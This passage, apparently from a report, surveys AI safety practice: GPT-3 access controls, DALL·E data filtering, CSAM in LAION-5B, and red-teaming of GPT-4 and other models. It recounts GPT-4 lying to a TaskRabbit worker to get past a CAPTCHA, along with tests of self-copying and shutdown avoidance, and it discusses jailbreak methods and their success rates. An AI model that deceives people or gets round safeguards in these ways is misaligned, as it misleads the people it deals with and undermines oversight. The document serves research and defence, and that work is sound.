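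In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. OpenAI attributed this to its progress on safeguards, which it said still included the review of applications. IT Pro asked whether every project would still need a review but got no reply before publication. The change shifted much of the work from choosing customers in advance to catching those who broke the rules.

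### What OpenAI learned from watching its customers

OpenAI described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). This is the best evidence on how the GPT-3 controls worked, although it is a company's account of its own product and contains few numbers.

OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception. Earlier operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited the length of the model's output. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts as a trial, and found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make misleading content look popular.

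The test was useful because it compared results with and without a safeguard, which developers seldom report. It does not prove that length limits are useless for everybody, because the customers had OpenAI's approval and knew the company was studying them, so they may have behaved better than anonymous users would.

The misuse OpenAI found also differed from what it had expected. It had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, both of which an ordinary customer with no political aim could produce. In some cases OpenAI had been slower to act because it had no clear policy on that kind of misuse.

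OpenAI's findings do not establish that influence operations were rare. A careful propagandist might request hundreds of innocent-looking posts that would each pass a filter, while a racist role-play is obvious from the text. The application reviews may also have turned away some of the people OpenAI feared most. OpenAI had designed its detection mainly around the risks it anticipated, which makes the unexpected findings more convincing. However, it did not publish how many cases of each kind it found or estimate how many it missed.

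Even so, OpenAI could not have learned this much from GPT-2. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse" of that model, but it could not see what most users were doing with it. With GPT-3, it had records of actual requests and could change its rules in response. It found that existing academic tests often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice, so it developed new tests and trained classifiers to recognise hate speech, harassment, erotic content and other prohibited material.

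OpenAI also used these classifiers to remove toxic text from training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have because it originally thought of the model as an internal research project. Monitoring customers gave OpenAI information for data checks and testing, as well as a way to catch offenders. It was an early form of the misuse detection that AI companies now run continuously.

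### From closed to open release

Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later joined Hugging Face, set out a six-level scale of AI release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are two points on that scale.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | Google's Imagen |
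| Gradual or staged | Get access to more of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own website or application | Midjourney |
| API | Connect their own programs to the model and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine and reuse the training data and code | BLOOM |

More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, but harder for the developer to control. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it describes a timetable more than a degree of access. People could download every version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published from the day it came out. Leaks can also disrupt the timetable. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12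 days.

A developer can also restrict who gets access at most levels, for instance by sharing a downloadable model only with approved researchers. Solaiman considers this a real but unreliable barrier, because a researcher can pass the file to a colleague.

Until GPT-2, developers had mostly published their language models. Afterwards, larger models tended to be closed, especially those from big companies, while models with fewer than 6 billion parameters usually remained more open. Concern about misuse may explain some of this, but the companies that could afford to train the largest models also had the most to gain from selling access to them.

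This is the basis of the main objection to controlled access, that it concentrates power. A few wealthy companies, mostly in Western countries, decide what people elsewhere may do with a general-purpose technology and which opinions or images are acceptable. Outsiders also need these companies' permission to look for faults. Tech Policy Press pointed out that customers could pay to use GPT-3, but only people at OpenAI and Microsoft, which had an exclusive licence, could examine the model itself.

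Shevlane replies that publishing a model spreads the freedom to use it but not the power to decide how others use it. If a company publishes a face recognition model, a citizen who objects to police surveillance gets a copy, but so do the police, and the citizen gains no say over what they do with it. The weak also don't necessarily benefit most from a tool that everyone can have. Employers can install surveillance software on their workers' computers, for example, and workers cannot do the same to them. Under controlled access, a developer could at least refuse to serve a government that wants to use AI for repression.

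The reply is persuasive against the idea that open release automatically makes power more equal, but less persuasive as a defence of the controls OpenAI used. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. For GPT-3, OpenAI wrote the rules and judged the applications itself. Researchers can also examine open weights without asking anyone, an advantage that the argument about freedom and power does not address. An API could offer part of this advantage if the developer ran outside researchers' tests on the model and sent back the results, but the developer would still choose whose tests to run.

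*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report on large general-purpose models, proposes a way to deal with that conflict of interest. A neutral "staged release board" would decide which people and organisations get early access to a model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would shut them out of the next release.

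## DALL·E 2 and the filtering of training data, 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a system that generates an image from a written description. As with GPT-3, it controlled access, at first letting only a limited number of people try the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* lists other controls, including filters on requests, limits on how many images a user could generate at once, and human review of questionable results. Controlling access does not stop the model from generating a violent picture in response to a harmless request, so OpenAI also changed the data the model learned from.

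The data checks of 2018 and 2019 mainly looked for groups of people missing from a dataset. An image generator trained on a violent photograph may learn to generate violent images or even reproduce the photograph, whereas a gender classifier trained on it can still only output "male" or "female". OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To prepare them, it filtered out violent and sexual images, corrected a bias that the filter had caused, and removed near-duplicates.

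### Filtering out violent and sexual images

OpenAI first defined the two categories it wanted to remove, graphic violence and sexual content. It gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each and trained classifiers on them. These were too few to cover everything on the internet, so OpenAI used two active learning techniques, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next.

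The first reduced false positives. OpenAI set the classifier to flag nearly every image that might be harmful, then had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier learned which images not to flag. However, the labellers saw only flagged images, so they could not find the harmful images it missed.

To find those images, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled examples, and tested them on the rest. This showed which bad images the classifier tended to miss. OpenAI then searched its unlabelled data for similar-looking images and had people label those too. If the classifier often missed violence in pencil drawings, for instance, the search would find more pencil drawings to train it on.

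For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI set the filter's threshold to favour recall, accepting that it would remove some acceptable images in order to catch more prohibited ones. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI reasoned that it could always teach a model more later, but that making a model forget something is much harder. Developers have since used the same argument for filtering out dangerous scientific knowledge.

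OpenAI tested the filter on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, by training one version on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it. OpenAI didn't publish how large the difference was, but the test was well designed, since the two versions differed only in their training data.

### How the filter made pictures of women rarer

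Filtering also had a side effect. When OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Images of women on the internet may be sexualised more often than images of men, so an accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers might also have been biased. To measure the effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that the frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

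These drops seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still make up about 48% of the mentions afterwards. The filter may have removed more women from certain kinds of picture, or the model may have exaggerated a modest imbalance. Word counts are also a rough measure, because a caption such as "a ceo at her desk" contains neither word.

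OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights in training. It illustrated the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. That leaves 25 dogs and 50 cats, so a model trained on them would probably draw too many cats. Giving each dog photograph twice the weight restores the balance.

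IBM's reweighing method, which works on the same principle, requires somebody to specify the groups. OpenAI wanted to correct imbalances without listing them all in advance. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to estimate which dataset an image came from. The weight of an image is then:

P(unfiltered|image)/P(filtered|image)

The numerator is the estimated probability that the image came from the unfiltered dataset, and the denominator is the probability that it came from the filtered one. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts four times.

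The formula gives the same answer in the cat-and-dog example. Suppose the classifier sees 600 images from each dataset. The unfiltered sample has 300 dogs and 300 cats, while the filtered sample has 200 dogs and 400 cats. The probability that a dog image comes from the unfiltered data is 300/500, or 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For a cat image, the probability is 300/700, which gives a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

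The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, every remaining image would get the same weight and the imbalance would stay. OpenAI therefore chose a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories, such as dogs, but not predict the filter's decision on a particular picture of a dog.

With the weights, the fall in "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% fall in "man" became a 1% rise. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias.

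Reweighting the training images addressed the damage done by the filter, but OpenAI did not present it as a cure for bias in general. The model trained on unfiltered data already drew too few female chief executives. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

OpenAI later addressed some of the remaining bias without changing the training data. A new technique made the results more varied when a user asked for a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

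### Removing near-duplicates to prevent copying

DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes reproduced a training image instead of creating a new one. Researchers call this memorisation, and it can infringe copyright or expose a photograph that somebody never meant to put online.

To measure how often the model copied its training images, OpenAI generated images from 50,000 captions in the training data and compared them with the originals. It found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the dataset. For example, the data might contain the same drawing of a clock at one o'clock, two o'clock and three o'clock.

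OpenAI decided to find groups of similar images and keep only one from each. Comparing every pair of images would have been difficult, because a dataset of 400 million images contains about 80 quadrillion pairs. OpenAI therefore sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar images and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With clusters of equal size, this cuts the number of comparisons to about a thousandth.

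On a small test subset, this method found 85% of duplicate pairs. It missed pairs split by a boundary between clusters. Clustering a different random sample of the data moves the boundaries, so OpenAI searched five clusterings in all. Searching all five found 97% of the pairs on a test subset. If each clustering had missed pairs independently, five would have found more than 99.9%, so some pairs were probably hard to place in the same cluster wherever the boundaries fell.

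Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the filter for violence and sex. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, since the clock drawings might also teach it to tell the time. It trained one model on the full data and one on the deduplicated data, and human evaluators slightly preferred the second. When OpenAI repeated its 50,000-caption test, it found no copies, even after comparing each new image with the whole training set.

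Zero copies in 50,000 attempts is a strong result, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 100,000. The test also used only one image per caption, while a person trying to extract a particular image could try hundreds of times.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched much harder for copies of training images in another image generator, Stable Diffusion. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears, so different noise should lead to different images. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images for each. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected that the model had copied a training image and compared the output with the training data.

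They found 109 copies, of which 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The researchers had deliberately searched among duplicated images, so their result does not prove that unique images are safe. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which appeared only once. The same kind of search in Stable Diffusion found none among 10,000 images. Imagen was a larger model, which the researchers thought gave it more capacity to memorise.

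Nasr and colleagues also tested deduplication on a standard collection of 50,000 tiny images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates, the number of training images that a model reproduced fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a greater benefit for large models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication. OpenAI's result supports this, but the experience with Imagen suggests that deduplication may not always eliminate copying.

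Deduplication takes little enough computing power for most developers to use it. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) searched two billion images used for Stable Diffusion in several days, on a machine with 32 GB of memory. They estimated that about 700 million, or a third, were duplicates. They also found heavily duplicated images that Stable Diffusion did not copy, so the number of duplicates is only one cause of copying. How distinctive the captions are may be another.

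A company that builds on somebody else's finished model cannot go back and clean the model's training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) therefore proposes a method that steers the model away from memorised images during generation.

### Why DALL·E 3 had looser filters

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the categories it considered most important, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed the filters because doing so left more data to train on and reduced the bias against generating women, who appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filters removed. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI had compensated for removing too many images of women by giving more weight to those that remained.

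The drawback was that early versions of DALL·E 3 could still generate nudity and sexual content. They sometimes produced suggestive pictures of people even when the request was innocent, such as one for someone enjoying a picnic. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch this. ChatGPT, through which people used the model, could refuse or rewrite a request. Classifiers and lists of blocked words screened the text, and another classifier checked the finished image.

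Checking the image matters because users can describe forbidden things in harmless words, such as "red liquid" for blood. But early versions of OpenAI's image classifier often failed when only a small part of a picture was offensive. OpenAI improved the classifier with cleaner training labels, artificial examples made by pasting a small offensive image into a harmless one, and checks of several parts of each picture. On 64 difficult images, the share the classifier caught rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. On a separate test, its false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

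This approach works only while the model stays on OpenAI's own computers, but it is easier to correct than a filter on training data. If OpenAI finds that an image classifier blocks too many harmless pictures of women, it can change the threshold without retraining the generator.

OpenAI still filtered training data for later models. DALL·E 3 had filters for the most explicit material, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, published in September 2025 for a video generator, has a section on filtering the training data.

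### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect DALL·E 2's training data, so the evidence that its filters worked comes from the company. By contrast, LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions, after filtering it for illegal content. Developers used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion.

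In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had got through filtering into a public dataset. The investigation began after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in the dataset (Fortune, 2023). Thiel's main method, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), was to compare hashes, or short digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images, so researchers could find the images without looking at them. A cryptographic hash recognises only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also recognise resized or compressed copies.

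404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. That is about one confirmed instance for every 5.8 million links. But The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the search covered only about 32 million entries and that the researchers called their count "a significant undercount".

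Thiel thought these images probably influenced models trained on the dataset, though not necessarily drastically. A model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity, so removing abuse images from the training data does not by itself remove the ability to generate new ones. Removing them is still necessary because they are illegal and harm the children in them. A broad filter for sexual content like DALL·E 2's goes further because it also removes much of the adult material.

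LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It complained that it had heard about the report from journalists only a day before publication. It then obtained 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and more from Thiel. LAION had computed hashes of its own images earlier in 2023 to stop people from tampering with the dataset, so it could compare the lists without opening any of the links.

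LAION (2024) published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 after removing 2,236 matching links. It also removed about 65 million other entries that had suspicious keywords and that its filters rated very likely to be unsafe. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries in all, including most pornography. Like OpenAI, LAION accepted losing many harmless images to reduce the risk of missing a bad one.

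LAION described 2,236 as an upper limit on links to known abuse images, since many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable for exact copies of images on the lists. But the figure is not an upper limit on all the abuse images in the original dataset, because LAION matched cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. LAION concluded that existing filters were not reliable enough on their own and recommended that other organisations use hash lists too.

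Correcting the list did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

The contrast with DALL·E 2 does not show that private datasets are cleaner. Thiel could find the images in LAION-5B because LAION had published the list, but outsiders cannot search a company's private data this way. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had since found such material in its own data and removed it before training its models. Amazon did not say where the images came from, which may make it harder for the police to find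 the perpetrators. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services in 2025, none with information it could act on. It received more than 12,000 other reports about abuse images in AI training data.

Hash lists cannot find new images, so developers also need classifiers. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one that detects child abuse images.

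Some policymakers have proposed a more drastic filter that would remove all pictures of children from training data. Ana-Maria Cretu of the German research centre CISPA and other researchers tested this idea, as described by Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They compared more than twenty methods for detecting children in images and found that the methods caught about 94% of such pictures. At that rate, a dataset with 100 million pictures of children would still contain about 6 million after filtering.

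The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them with a harmless substitute for illegal content. Filtering made the forbidden images harder to generate, but not hard enough to stop a determined user. It also affected other images, as OpenAI's filter had. When asked for a picture of a mother, the models trained on filtered data left out the babies, as expected, but also made the women look noticeably older.

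## GPT-4 and testing by people who try to break the model, 2022–2026

OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. Filtering the training data was a small part of that work. OpenAI removed some erotic text, but a model that is useful to chemists and programmers has to learn things that criminals could also use. Before the release, the company therefore asked outside experts to try to make GPT-4 misbehave.

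### Why a fixed list of questions was not enough

Many tests of language models use a fixed list of questions, known as a benchmark. OpenAI built some for GPT-4 containing requests for hate speech, self-harm advice and help with crimes, and used classifiers and people to check the answers. A developer can run the same questions on every new version to see whether it has improved.

GPT-4 accepts any text, and a benchmark covers only a tiny part of what people might type. If a model's vocabulary contains 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^47 ways to string ten of them together. Most are gibberish, but people can phrase a single harmful request in far more ways than a benchmark can include, and a model that refuses one wording may answer another. A benchmark also covers only the harms its writers thought of. Customers had already misused GPT-3 in ways OpenAI had not expected.

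Benchmarks also tend to test a model by itself, but customers use a product that may include filters, a search engine and other software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of tests at Microsoft, describes red-teaming as a way to imitate real attacks on the whole product.

The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a game with blue pieces for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. In American exercises during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. A red team for a language model has a less definite enemy, since it may have to imitate a terrorist, a fraudster or a bored teenager. It also looks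 for unintended harm.

### What the experts found in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a public account of the model's risks and safeguards, describes the tests. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, computer security, disinformation, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of GPT-4, including one with few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. Testing began in the areas that seemed most dangerous, and OpenAI ran further rounds as it changed the model.

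| Area | What the experts tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Researching nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines | GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours, but many answers were vague, impractical or wrong |
| Computer security | Finding and exploiting faults in software | GPT-4 explained some faults but was poor at exploiting them |
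| Fraud | Writing deceptive emails to a company's employees | The emails were realistic if the tester supplied background on the target |
| Propaganda | Producing plans and messages for a propagandist | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
| Autonomy | Getting GPT-4 to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | GPT-4 was ineffective |

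The comparison with search engines was sensible because much of the information was already public, so the test needed to show how much GPT-4 adds. However, OpenAI did not publish how many questions the experts asked, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model saved that much time. The experts also did not estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to build a weapon. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get.

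Some dangers appeared only when testers connected GPT-4 to other software. One tester gave the model access to web search and several chemistry programs, and it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester had chosen a medicine as a safe example, but OpenAI warned that the same approach might work for dangerous compounds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested how well GPT-4 could act on its own. It connected GPT-4 to a program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker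 that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A benchmark would probably have missed GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker, because nobody had written a question to test for it. But one example does not show how often GPT-4 would deceive people. The finding that GPT-4 could not copy itself is also weaker than it looks, because ARC did not test the final version and could not fine-tune the versions it had. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

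OpenAI used the experts' findings to decide which safeguards and automatic tests to build. It also used prompts they had written to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. In part of this training, another copy of GPT-4 classified each answer according to written rules, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a forbidden answer. The model being trained was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Without the second reward, it could have scored well by refusing almost everything.

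The released model gave forbidden answers 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In a test where models continue snippets of web text, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare two different models, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from red-teaming. Comparing two versions of GPT-4, one trained with the experts' prompts and one without, would have been a better test of that.

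OpenAI acknowledged other limits. People could still jailbreak GPT-4, or get it to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI had designed and tested those safeguards mostly in English. Most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a university or industry background, which probably influenced the risks they looked for.

### The public test at DEF CON

OpenAI chose GPT-4's testers, who worked in private. In August 2023, the organisers of the Generative Red Team Challenge let anyone willing to queue at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, test AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

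The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a sum wrongly, invent a US law or call one group of people less valuable than another. Each participant had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and submitted a conversation for grading if it seemed to have met the goal.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them. The graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides give 45.39%, which does not match their totals. ITPro Today reported that 76% of submissions for faulty maths succeeded, as did 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information.

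These percentages do not measure how often the models failed, because people submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. Accepted submissions made up 15% of all conversations. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while a task about inconsistent answers to questions about minority and majority groups drew 191, so the event produced much less evidence about unequal treatment.

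The results also do not show which company's model was safest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organisers' final report, explains that the data did not identify the companies. Some had supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete products with extra safeguards.

The event was more useful for learning how ordinary conversations go wrong. Many successful attempts looked much like normal use. People often tell a chatbot their preferences or circumstances for context, which may accidentally steer it towards the answer they want to hear instead of a true one. The organisers also found that the models usually matched the aggressiveness of a user's messages but did not escalate it.

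DEF CON's 2024 event focused on how to report flaws in a single model, whereas the 2023 event had focused on prompts that made several models misbehave, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024). *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model, and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, so participants had to compare what the model did with its documentation. This takes longer than collecting bad answers, but the results are more useful to developers.

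### Experts, crowds and machines

Companies have kept using outside experts and recruited them more widely. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.

In one task from a red-teaming challenge run by Singapore's government, testers needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get protected information out of a model in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, a simple question worked immediately, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). A red team working only in English would have thought the safeguard was fairly good. The task was picked out because it was striking, so the usual gap between the languages may be much smaller.

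In March and April 2025, a public contest drew far more attempts than the one at DEF CON. The security company Gray Swan ran it for a month with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants tried to make AI agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 62,000 successes, or 3.4%. Prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies to analyse a public contest in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models.

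In automated red-teaming, one model writes requests, the model under test answers them, and a third program judges whether the answers are harmful. The attacking model can revise its requests and try again. This takes little enough effort to repeat thousands of times, although people still have to decide what counts as harmful. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, 190 automated and 38 done by people. They drew these from public reports, and researchers probably publish new automated methods more readily than routine manual tests, so the share of automated work in companies could be quite different.

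### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by December 2025. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests to the same model. They found one in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

Jailbreaks were becoming harder to find in some systems. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two unnamed models released six months apart. The older model took 10 minutes and the newer one more than 7 hours. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well, with success rates of 98% and 89%.

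Several companies had added safeguards in the meantime, including filters that block jailbreaks while a model is in use. The institute attributed the progress to these safeguards and to more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. Greater capability by itself did little to make models more resistant. In data from an earlier public contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

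The 40-fold increase is progress, but it comes from comparing two models on one of the best-defended subjects. On a single model, the institute needed 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking an open-weight model, which people can run without the developer's filters, took 20 minutes.

The times also measure different kinds of work. For the older model, the expert spent 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the newer model required a new attack. If somebody published that attack, others might need only minutes to repeat it until the company fixed the fault. The institute expects, though, that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. It also tested only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct or a novice could use them.

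### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. A low rate can be misleading, because attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and 87% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100).

This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent. But an attack may work often for some requests and never for others, in which case repeating it helps less. A skilled attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

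Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. If one company reports the result of a single try and another reports the best of 100, the same attack on the same model might score 2% in the first report and 87% in the second. They liken this to comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one. Adding more patients would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers measure different things.

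The 3.4% success rate in Gray Swan's contest for agents is an average over every attempt by a crowd, including the clumsy ones. The UK institute's 98% is the success rate of a finished jailbreak, measured after an expert had found one that worked. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them does not mean that the institute tested weaker models.

Another difficulty is deciding which attempts succeeded. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on each of two models, and 20 succeed on the first and 40 on the second. If an automatic judge recognises every success but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, it will report 69 successes for the first model and 88 for the second. Attacks succeed twice as often on the second model, but its reported success rate is only about a quarter higher. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define what counts as success and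 which attackers they are imitating before they compare any numbers.

A model that passes every test can also still fail often in use. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, chosen at random from typical user requests, and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of doing so. The tests therefore can't rule out a rate of about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would fail about 10,000 times a day. Even this estimate is too optimistic if attackers choose their requests carefully or if the model behaves better when a request looks like a test.

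### The dispute over what red-teaming proves

The best-known criticism is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and at DEF CON. It found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what a company should publish afterwards. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and companies often described their fixes in so little detail that outsiders could not tell whether they worked. The paper concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

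The researchers also noted that none of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. Internal teams may hesitate to recommend withholding one because their employer wants to sell it, while outside teams usually have no power to insist. This concern is reasonable, but the six cases are weak evidence for it because the researchers found them through public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandoned a model after testing might never have published a report. Testing can also be useful without stopping a release, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4 considerably before releasing it.

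The criticism of how red teams spend their time is stronger. In the exercises with crowds, people had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce. Experts had more time, and two companies described testing that lasted six or seven months, but the companies chose the experts and so influenced what they looked for. A long list of faults may therefore reflect the testers' interests as much as the model's weaknesses.

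In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues tested one such influence, the instructions given to testers. The 228 examples they reviewed ranged from a one-line request to make an AI behave badly to several hundred words of rules and strategies. Because the review shows only that instructions vary, they also ran an experiment. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them to name different harms in more or less detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model then used each version to write 100 attacks for each of five open-weight models, or 22,500 in all.

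The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Defining the harm lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the factor of 1.31 from changing the model under attack.

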